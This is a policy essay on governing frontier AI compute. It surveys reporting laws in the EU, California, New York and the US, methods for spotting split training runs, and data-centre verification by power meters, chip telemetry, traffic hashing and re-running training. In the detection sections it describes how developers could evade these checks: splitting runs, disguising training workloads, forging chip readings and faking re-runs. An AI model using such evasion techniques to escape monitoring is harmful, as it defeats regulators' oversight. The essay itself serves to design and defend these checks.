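Companies could report most of these figures quarterly, within 30 days of the quarter's end. Training runs need earlier reporting, because a report filed afterwards comes too late to inform any decision about the run. A developer would file an estimate before starting, correct it within two weeks if it changed by more than 30%, and file a final figure 30 days after finishing.

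The same chips would appear in reports from the chipmaker, the data centre, the cloud firm and the developer. Comparing the reports can reveal discrepancies, but adding them together would count those chips four times. Each site therefore needs an identification number that every company uses.

Definitions need as much care as thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework for listing third-party audits and comparable company reports as duties when they depend on other things being in place first.

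### The European rules

The European Union has the most demanding reporting law in force. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with training compute above 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission. The law applies to models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer must notify it within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

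Developers are expected to make the estimate before the main training run begins. This timing matters more now than when legislators chose the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because a data centre with 100,000 H100e, running at 30% utilisation, passes it in about two days.

Under the guidelines, a developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, running time and utilisation, or by counting the operations from the model's design. Either method is acceptable if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A company that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and so doesn't notify, could therefore have used up to 10.4 × 10^24.

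What counts towards the total is less obvious. The developer includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples it threw away. It can leave out:

- safety tests and other evaluations;
- experiments that only taught its researchers something;
- auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training;
- the training of a larger "parent" model from which it distils a smaller one.

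The last exclusion could hide much of the compute behind a model. As an invented example, suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model that it never releases and 6 × 10^24 to train a smaller model that learns from it. The smaller model alone would be under the threshold, although much of its ability came from the parent. Because experiments are also excluded, reported training compute can be far below what a company uses for research.

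The Act separately requires technical documentation, which under Annex XI includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, kinds of input and output, training compute, training time and energy use. The annex doesn't specifically mention active parameters, so officials may need to ask for them. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can see the documentation on request, and companies building on the model receive a shorter version that includes its architecture and size. Openly licensed models are exempt unless they are classed as posing systemic risk, which is presumed for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

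The notification and documentation that the EU AI Act requires from developers do not include processing volume. The European Commission must keep what it receives confidential. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and issue fines, but developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that implements it require data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report figures every year, including their IT power, total and IT energy use, water use, floor area and data traffic. A site at the threshold could hold about 500 H100e, which makes it far too small for satellites to find reliably.

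These reports would remove most of the error in Epoch AI's power estimates but leave the larger error, because operators don't have to list their AI chips and the measure of server capacity is designed for ordinary processors. Data traffic can't replace token counts either, since one video can use as much traffic as a huge amount of text. Governments and the Commission see the figures for individual sites, while the public database shows only national and EU totals. Data centres used exclusively for defence or civil protection are exempt.

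### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. They must publish a report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and kinds of output. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours.

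Reports under SB 53 are useful for tracking safety practices but of little use for measuring AI. A report implies that a model's training used more than 10^26 FLOP, but not whether it used twice that or fifty times as much. It also lists the kinds of data the model produces, but this is only a small part of its architecture.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor negotiated changes that made it resemble the Californian law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds for large developers. Companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act adds no requirement to report parameter or token counts.

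| Rule | Compute | Architecture | Processing volume | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | Training compute | No | No | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, documentation | Training compute | Type, parameters, kinds of data | No | EU and national officials on request; part goes to business customers |
| EU data-centre reporting | IT power and energy, not AI chips | No | No | Officials; the public sees totals |
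| California SB 53 | Only that it exceeds 10^26 FLOP | Kinds of output | No | Public; incident and internal-risk reports go to the state |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Only that it exceeds 10^26 FLOP | Kinds of output | No | Public; incident reports go to the state |

### What became of the American federal rules

The United States briefly had a broader rule under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

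The cluster threshold shows why a reporting form needs exact units. The order set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second but didn't specify a number format. Reaching it takes about 50,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and about 101,000 in 16-bit, but only about 25,000 if the count uses the 8-bit "sparsity" figure in Nvidia's data sheets.

The Commerce Department proposed two regulations to go with the order. The first, from January 2024, would have made American cloud firms identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The second, from September 2024, would have required quarterly reports on training runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized either one.

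No federal duty to report compute replaced it. Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. In August 2026 the White House met the largest AI companies to discuss rules for frontier models. The rulebook stayed private, which annoyed smaller laboratories, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

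### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the accord's four measures. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and give the reports to an independent committee of its board.

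None of those measures involves giving figures to the government. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes extracts in which the auditors report to the board. The companies also agreed to meet each other to set standards, which could eventually produce common definitions. But even if every company complied fully, the government would not learn how many chips Meta has or how many tokens Google processes.

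*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The accord has no penalties. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire auditors by the end of December 2026 and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. The accord leaves open whether these steps will become law, and such a law could require that a regulator receive the auditors' findings.

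### Cloud customers, chip locations and Congress

American cloud firms still have no binding duty to verify their customers' identities or report them to the government, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, June 2026). They probably know who their biggest customers are, but this informal knowledge doesn't regularly reach officials.

The main bill on remote access to chips is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. It would let the Commerce Department treat remote use of a chip as an export. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), if the department then wrote rules, cloud firms would have to check that buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. Carnegie also gives the opposing argument that leaving cloud access unregulated lets Washington see what Chinese companies are doing. At present, the cloud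 firms hold most of this information, and they declined to share such figures with ChinaTalk.

Egan and Heim proposed a middle course in 2023, in which the government would require customer checks above a compute threshold and refuse service only to particular customers. Unlike an exported chip, a rented one can be switched off. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* similarly favours restricting named companies over a broad ban. The restrictions on overseas rentals announced by the Commerce Department in November 2026 make customer checks more urgent under either approach, because a cloud firm can't turn away Chinese customers without identifying them.

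Another bill, the Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have location verification. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted. These measures would help counter smuggling but wouldn't show what a chip was being used for.

Three broader proposals would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Their access would probably give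 officials the best view of model architecture and unreleased models, but most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

### Can cloud firms spot a large training run?

A reporting threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it. Some bank customers break up large transfers to avoid money-laundering checks, and an AI developer could similarly divide one training run among several accounts or cloud firms.

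In June 2025 RAND, an American research institute, used game theory, the mathematics of strategic behaviour, to study whether a developer could hide a training run by dividing it into small jobs. It found that a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, by splitting it into dozens of jobs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would be more than 170 times as large and harder to conceal this way. The result is still a good reason not to rely on each firm checking only its own jobs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also concludes that divided runs will be hard to detect unless cloud firms share information.

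Seferis and Fist are more optimistic. Their method has two stages:

1. Each cloud firm compares every job's total compute, speed and connections between chips with set thresholds. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds any of them counts as possible training. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, they suggest a compute threshold of 10^24, so that fragments of a larger run still show up.
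2. The firms report these jobs under a customer identifier. A central body adds up the jobs that one customer ran in sequence, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, inspectors investigate.

The logic is sound because splitting a run doesn't reduce the computing it needs, and adding decoy activity only increases it. But the paper argues for its method without testing it on real cloud records. The method also depends on firms recognising the same customer behind different company names, so a form should ask for the ultimate owner.

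False alarms could be a bigger problem than the speed threshold's proponents expect. They want the threshold low enough that evading it would stretch a training run to at least three years. For a run of 10^26 operations, that means inspecting anyone whose chips can do about 10^18 operations a second, or little more than 500 H100s at peak speed. Plenty of companies rent that many to serve customers. Inspectors would need a quick way to clear them, such as a customer's declaration backed by evidence of ordinary inference traffic.

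The authors acknowledge that the method fails if the parts of a training run hardly need to communicate. Models trained this way so far are small compared with leading models, but the technique is improving. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) proposes in response that governments register clusters above a threshold for either computing speed or memory, and also use chip tracking, whistleblowers and forensic accounting. The memory threshold is a sensible addition because a cluster needs enough memory to hold the model, however slowly it trains.

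*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would take total control of the infrastructure. That seems too strong for reporting, which can be useful even when it is incomplete. A government that receives honest figures from the ten largest developers knows far more than one that receives none, even if another developer conceals its figures.

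### Should reporting be compulsory?

Voluntary reporting is quick to set up and can cover more than legislators would require. CAISI tested unreleased models in 2026 because companies agreed to it. Officials and engineers can also change a voluntary form in a week if a question is badly worded.

This approach is weak because companies choose what to disclose. A company might announce a record number of chips without disclosing how few are working, or stop publishing a figure when it begins to fall. Participation is also uneven, and the company a government most needs information from may decline to take part. Seven leading American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety and security in 2023, but Egan and Heim expected these to have little effect on the rest of the industry.

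Compulsory reporting reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, because a company can still choose the most convenient permitted method or interpret an exclusion broadly. Most objections to compulsory reporting concern three things.

**Trade secrets.** A model's parameter count can help competitors work out how its developer achieved a result and what the model costs to run. Governments already handle comparable secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, American companies that make more than 30 tonnes a year of certain chemicals must declare their production to the Commerce Department, and the law protects their business information. Confidential reporting should also raise fewer constitutional problems in the United States than forced publication. The constitutionality of forced publication was a concern behind Trump's December 2025 order. Architecture is the most sensitive of the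 three quantities and the least necessary to collect every quarter, so a regulator could request it only for the largest models.

For a company spending $100 million on a training run, paying a few staff to fill in forms is a minor expense. Developers can estimate training compute fairly easily, which is partly why the Commission chose it for its threshold, and cloud firms already bill by the chip-hour. Reporting how many tokens a company processes would take more work, because companies count tokens differently. The burden would fall hardest on small cloud firms, which is a reason to set higher reporting thresholds rather than to abandon reporting.

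**Security.** A register of every large site, its chips and its tenants would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service or a saboteur. After the 2026 breaches of systems connected to the CIA and FBI, companies have good reason to doubt that the government will keep such a register safe. The best protection is to collect less, and a regulator doesn't need model weights, code or customers' data to measure compute. It can also store site addresses in a separate system from tenants' names.

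On balance, the case for requiring companies to report is strongest for a few figures: chips sold and installed, IT power, large cloud customers, training compute and tokens processed. Governments would be wise to keep voluntary arrangements for matters that are hard to quantify, such as what an unreleased model can do.

### Powers, staff and penalties

Reporting should rest on a statute. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, too short to build up a useful series of figures. The statute needs to require companies to keep supporting records for several years, let officials demand those records, and specify which agencies may see what companies report. Egan and Heim also want guidance on competition law, so that cloud firms can warn each other about suspicious customers without being accused of collusion.

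The agency needs an encrypted filing system, preferably one that takes figures directly from companies' billing and inventory software. It also needs staff who can spot implausible figures. For example, a developer might report 10^25 FLOP from 50,000 H100e running for 60 days. That implies a utilisation of about 2%, so the chips were mostly idle, they were doing something else, or the number is wrong. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would have many other duties besides reviewing company reports.

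Auditors would compare a sample of reports with invoices, electricity bills and delivery records, and sometimes with instrument readings or inspection findings from inside the data centre. RAND has looked to the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries for lessons on making AI developers comply with security standards. An auditor chosen and paid by the company may be reluctant to upset it, so the government should at least approve the choice.

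Employees can expose false figures that auditors miss. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who knows that a chip count is false may fall outside the protected group and would then have to rely on general whistleblower law. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. IFP wants Congress to pass federal protections for AI workers. For reporting to work, those protections should cover anyone who reveals a materially false return, including contractors and data-centre technicians, even if the falsehood creates no safety risk.

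Penalties have to be large enough to matter to these companies. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit. For a company with $70 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $2.1 billion. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is less than eight minutes of that company's revenue.

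## Checking company figures inside the data centre

A fine for false reporting deters a company only if someone can show that a report is false. Invoices and electricity bills help, but a company that has falsified its report may have falsified those too. Inspectors can instead check the site itself. Suppose a company declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s and says that all of them serve customers. An inspector with a list can count the chips, but finding out what they are doing requires instruments, many of which are still experimental.

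*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking declared uses of compute from finding undeclared ones. For declared uses, an inspector asks whether the company did the work it reported and whether that work followed the rules. For undeclared uses, the inspector asks whether the declared chips did anything else and whether the company has undeclared chips elsewhere. A government needs answers to all four questions, because a company could report half of its work accurately and leave out the rest. Finding hidden sites depends largely on intelligence agencies and chip tracking.

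Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that could each, if fully developed, answer all four questions. Three use equipment: security features built into AI chips, recorders on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If the approaches were used together, a company that defeated one would still have to defeat the rest.

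| Check | What it can confirm | What it leaves open | Equipment needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and site visits | Number and type of chips | What the chips do | Little or none | Usable now |
| Site power meter | Electricity used, and perhaps whether the site is training | Architecture and tokens | One fast meter per power supply | Meters exist; training detection works in simulation |
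| Probe on a chip's power cable | Training or inference on that chip | Other chips | One probe per chip checked | Laboratory test |
| The chip's own readings | Training or inference, and memory used | Whether the readings are genuine | Software, plus protected hardware if the owner might cheat | Usable by cloud firms |
| Recorder on outside cables | What data entered and left | Work whose results stay inside | Gateway devices and storage | Design |
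| Security features in chips | Which model, data and code produced a result | Whether someone has broken the security | Suitable chips and software | Partly available |
| Re-running samples | Architecture, training compute and tokens of declared work | Undeclared work | Saved records and a trusted cluster | Research |

### Counting the chips

An inspector can check a random sample of serial numbers instead of all 100,000. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. To find undeclared chips, the inspector has to pick servers in the halls and look for their chips on the list. Comparing the building with its plans could also reveal a hidden room.

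A serial number on a label is weak evidence because a company can move the label to another server, as in the Supermicro allegations. Baker and colleagues suggest using identifiers that are hard to fake, backed up by cameras.

Auditors can do some of these checks remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections and live walkthroughs as relatively established methods. In a walkthrough the auditor directs the camera, which makes it harder for the company to show only one well-prepared room. The paper rates audits of the capacity that cloud firms provide to customers as novel.

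*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes physical inspection as deployable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. A company could remove chips the day after a visit. Surprise visits make this riskier for the company, and cameras or seals can cover the time between visits.

### Power readings

During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Inference has no shared cycle, because the chips continually start new requests and finish old ones.

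Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this difference to design a detector that takes readings from a meter on a whole site's power supply. Overheating chips and congested networks change the length of the cycle, so the detector tracks the cycle as it drifts instead of looking for a fixed one. It needs at least two readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

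The researchers then tried eight ways to disguise training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A government monitoring 100 honest sites at that rate would get a false alarm about every ten days. In small-scale training, the disguise also took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

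All the power readings in the study are simulated, and the main tests assume that nothing between the chips and the meter smooths out the power cycle. The hidden run also accounts for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. A run on 10,000 of the 100,000 H100s would probably be much harder to detect, yet at 30% utilisation it would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days. The detector responds to a repeating schedule, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off.

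A site meter can't show a model's architecture, because it combines thousands of chips into a single figure. The length of the training cycle depends on the model's size, the amount of data per step, how engineers divide the work, the network and the chips, so many different models could produce the same pattern.

Measurements taken close to a chip contain more information. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the brief parameter update at the end of each step, which does not happen during inference.

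Training was hardest to detect when it updated only a small set of parameters and mixed those updates with ordinary inference. Software that had no prior examples of this disguise caught it 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time once the researchers added a rule for the dip in power during an update. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested only one chip, with models of up to 21 billion parameters, so we don't yet know how well the detection works on other hardware.

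Gargiulo and Kulp also cite attacks in which other researchers recovered a model's architecture, and even its weights, from physical signals. Power readings at the site meter don't reveal architecture, but readings at the chip might, so companies have reason to worry about probes. Gargiulo and Kulp's software worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, so inspectors could use a slower probe, which would presumably reveal less.

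### Readings from the chips

Nvidia's data-centre chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and other measurements. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second from nine GPU models. Their software identified training with 98.2% accuracy without slowing the chips or examining the model or its data. Over five rounds, the researchers disguised workloads in new ways and improved the software to detect them. Accuracy on the hardest disguised workloads was 43% to 87%.

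The software wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training samples as training. At that rate, an inspector checking 100,000 chips that were not training, one by one, would wrongly flag about 3,000. The inspector would do better to look for large groups of connected chips that all appear to be training, especially since the software caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips.

These readings are easy to forge because they reach the inspector through software that the operator controls. The operator can make up the numbers, or record the readings during ordinary inference and replay them while the chips are training. Cloud firms could use the method on their customers now, because the firm controls the underlying machine and a customer normally can't forge its readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold against the owner of the chips only if the hardware stops anyone from switching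 off or altering the readings. An independent power meter would be a partial check, since forged readings would have to match it.

### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording all the data crossing a cluster's outside cables without showing it to the inspector. Their device calculates a hash of the traffic, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can practically reconstruct the traffic from its hash, but changing one character of the traffic would change the hash. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the company keeps the data. Later the inspector can pick a hash and require the company to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work produced it.

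The company could still try to smuggle out information through the timing of messages or unused parts of their headers. The device therefore retimes the traffic and overwrites those parts with random numbers that both sides help to generate. An optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything the inspector receives. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, which matters because nobody can yet reliably rule out a hidden flaw in a rival's chip.

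The design needs a lot of storage. A chatbot service may send each token separately with about 200 bytes of packaging, so a site that writes a trillion tokens a day could have to store 200 terabytes of packaging alone. The design is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving through the cables, but it doesn't directly prevent the run itself. Inspectors would still have to watch for hidden transmitters and for people carrying out storage drives.

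Recorders between the chips could capture the training itself, but they could keep only samples of the data. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single recorder would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. Recording everything that individual chips exchange would mean redesigning hardware beside them or in the same package. Nobody has yet worked out how to tell from such recordings whether a cluster ran only the declared program.

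### Security features in the chips

A chip could also sign a certificate stating which model, data and code produced a result. This would give the inspector the most direct evidence of a model's architecture. Such certificates rely on *secure boot*, which lets a chip run only approved system software, and benefit from *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without revealing the data to each other. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), no company yet sells a system that certifies every output with its input and model.

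The chips' security features are the main weakness. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. An owner with a government's help and unlimited physical access to the chips is a much more dangerous attacker. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

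### Re-running declared work

An inspector who can't trust the company's chips can repeat some of the work on other chips. During training, the company saves snapshots of the model, along with the data and code it used. The inspector randomly picks intervals between snapshots, re-runs the training for those intervals and checks that the results approximately match. Small differences are normal because chips don't all round numbers in the same way.

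The sampling works as it does for serial numbers. If a company divides a run into 10,000 intervals and falsifies 1% of them, re-running 300 gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. That takes 3% of the original compute. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s at 30% utilisation would need about two months to do the re-running.

A dishonest company could write "training" code that copies finished parameters hidden in the data. The re-run would match even though no training had taken place. The company could also join the records of two different runs, so that only the join was false and a random sample would almost certainly miss it. Proposed defences include starting from random parameters, shuffling the data in an order the company can't choose, and running cheap tests on every interval. Researchers have tested these defences only on a limited scale.

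*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies the idea to a contractor that adapts a client's model. The contractor seals a record of each step, and the auditor uses these records to choose which intervals to re-run. The auditor also has to open the saved models and data for those intervals, which many companies would refuse. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead uses mathematical proofs to check samples of a model's calculations, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. It points out that proving a replay correct doesn't prove that the original run took place.

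Re-running also doesn't show what else the chips did. For this, Baker and colleagues propose *compute accounting*, which compares the declared work with the total time the chips were running, as measured by power meters. But the inspector has to assume a utilisation rate. For example, the 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the company declares 2 × 10^26 FLOP of work, that takes 70 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, nearly everything available. At 50% it takes only 56 million, leaving enough time for another 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who assumes 40% could miss a large secret run, while one who assumes 50% could accuse an honest company that manages only 40%.

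Staff may know things that the instruments can't establish. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, and many of them might notice a large undeclared project. Baker and colleagues suggest sending employees to an inspector's office on a regular schedule, so that the company can't tell which of them reported something. Programmes like this need little new technology, but a company could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, which would be easier if AI agents did more of the research.

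### Time and cost

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but probably could within a few years of serious effort. The report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that companies can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

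This conclusion holds only if states install purpose-built devices in data centres and jointly build a neutral data centre for sensitive checks. Both sides would also have to inspect all the hardware, monitor it continuously and protect it against very capable attackers. The conclusion doesn't cover AI in weapons. Verification there would probably be limited even after five years of serious effort, according to the report.

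Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their recorder to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

A demonstration is far from a working system, though. Precise accounting could require a sensor on every chip, or millions in total. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether checks built into hardware could work between rival states. The most optimistic experts expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Research funding has been modest. One leading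 family of designs received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

A government checking companies on its own soil can start sooner. It can visit sites, install meters, require cloud firms to monitor their customers' chips, and punish tampering through the courts. These measures would confirm chip counts and power use fairly well, but training compute and architecture only roughly, if at all.

### Trade secrets and sabotage

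The main objection to these checks is that they could do more damage than the cheating they prevent. To re-run training, someone has to handle the model, data and code, which are the things a competitor would most like to steal. A device attached to thousands of servers could also give a foreign government a way to spy on them or shut them down. A state may reasonably refuse both checks, especially at a site that does military work.

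Hashed records partly address this objection, because the company can commit to its data now and disclose only the samples an inspector later requests. The samples could go to a jointly secured computing site, where the company would control all outside communication and the inspector would make sure nobody had tampered with the machines. The only result to leave the site might be "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues recommend that the devices have simple, openly published designs and no internet connection. The company could take apart a random sample of them to look for hidden functions.

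Limiting how fast data can leave the site protects a model's weights much better than it protects training methods. At a hypothetical limit of 1,000 bits a second, copying out a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years, but a one-page description of a new training method could leave in less than a minute.

A determined state might also be able to defeat these checks. The UN board's scientists doubt that today's confidential computing is secure against every government, and Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for a neutral data centre as research that still needs doing. In the meantime, they advise governments not to put AI data centres beside sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could one day visit the chips without seeing anything else.

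## Working out a model's architecture and training compute

Instruments in a data centre may show that the chips are training a model, but they reveal little about the model itself. To learn more, an analyst usually has to start by examining the model. How much the analyst can learn depends mostly on whether the developer publishes the model's weights (the values of all its parameters), sells access to it as a service, or keeps it secret.

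### When the weights are public

A published model comes with a short configuration file that lists its layers and their dimensions. Anyone who can read the file can work out the parameter counts on a calculator. Take DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, meaning that most of its parameters sit in separate blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. V3 has 61 layers, and 58 of them contain 256 of these experts each. Each expert has three grids of parameters measuring 2,048 by 7,168. Epoch AI used these figures to check the model's size:

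**58 layers × 256 experts × 3 grids × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion parameters**

In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) gives a total of 671 billion parameters. The experts hold about 654 billion of these, which leaves about 17 billion for the rest of the model. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, or about 20 billion parameters, plus nearly all of the other 17 billion. That makes about 37 billion active parameters, which matches DeepSeek's figure.

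The files also show the number format of the stored parameters and whether the model has components for handling images or sound. An analyst can calculate from the design of the layers how much memory the model needs for each token of earlier conversation, which affects how many users one chip can serve. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, gives this figure as 70 kilobytes for V3 and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

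Weights are much less informative about how the developer trained the model. They don't record the number of training tokens, the chips, the failed runs or the earlier experiments. DeepSeek's R1, the model that caught American agencies off guard in January 2025, has exactly the same architecture as V3. DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 further training in reasoning, rewarding it for correct answers, and the layer sizes don't show this. V3 had itself learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of an R1-type model, which outsiders know because DeepSeek disclosed it in the report.

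### Two ways to estimate training compute

An analyst who knows a model's size and its number of training tokens can count the operations:

**Training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. The training software then works backwards through the layers to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

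The formula leaves out attention, the arithmetic a model does to compare each token with earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues include it and estimate that V3 requires about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under the formula. Their figure raises the total by 13%, to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a small difference compared with most errors in this field.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

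**Training compute = number of chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation**

DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which match the H100's computing power but have slower connections, according to SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, the main training run, or 54 days on those chips. Anyone can calculate utilisation without a published figure by dividing the training compute, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the most that the chips could have done in that time. The result depends on the peak speed assumed for the chips.

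| Peak speed of one chip | Most the chips could have done | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 35% |
| 8-bit, slower version of the chip, 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 23% |
| 8-bit, 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 17% |

Epoch AI published the middle figure, assuming that DeepSeek had the slower version. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and some of it in 16-bit, so neither peak is exactly right. Zhao and colleagues use the 16-bit peak and report 39% or 44%, depending on how they count attention. The table gives 35% for the same run, and attention accounts for the difference from their 39%.

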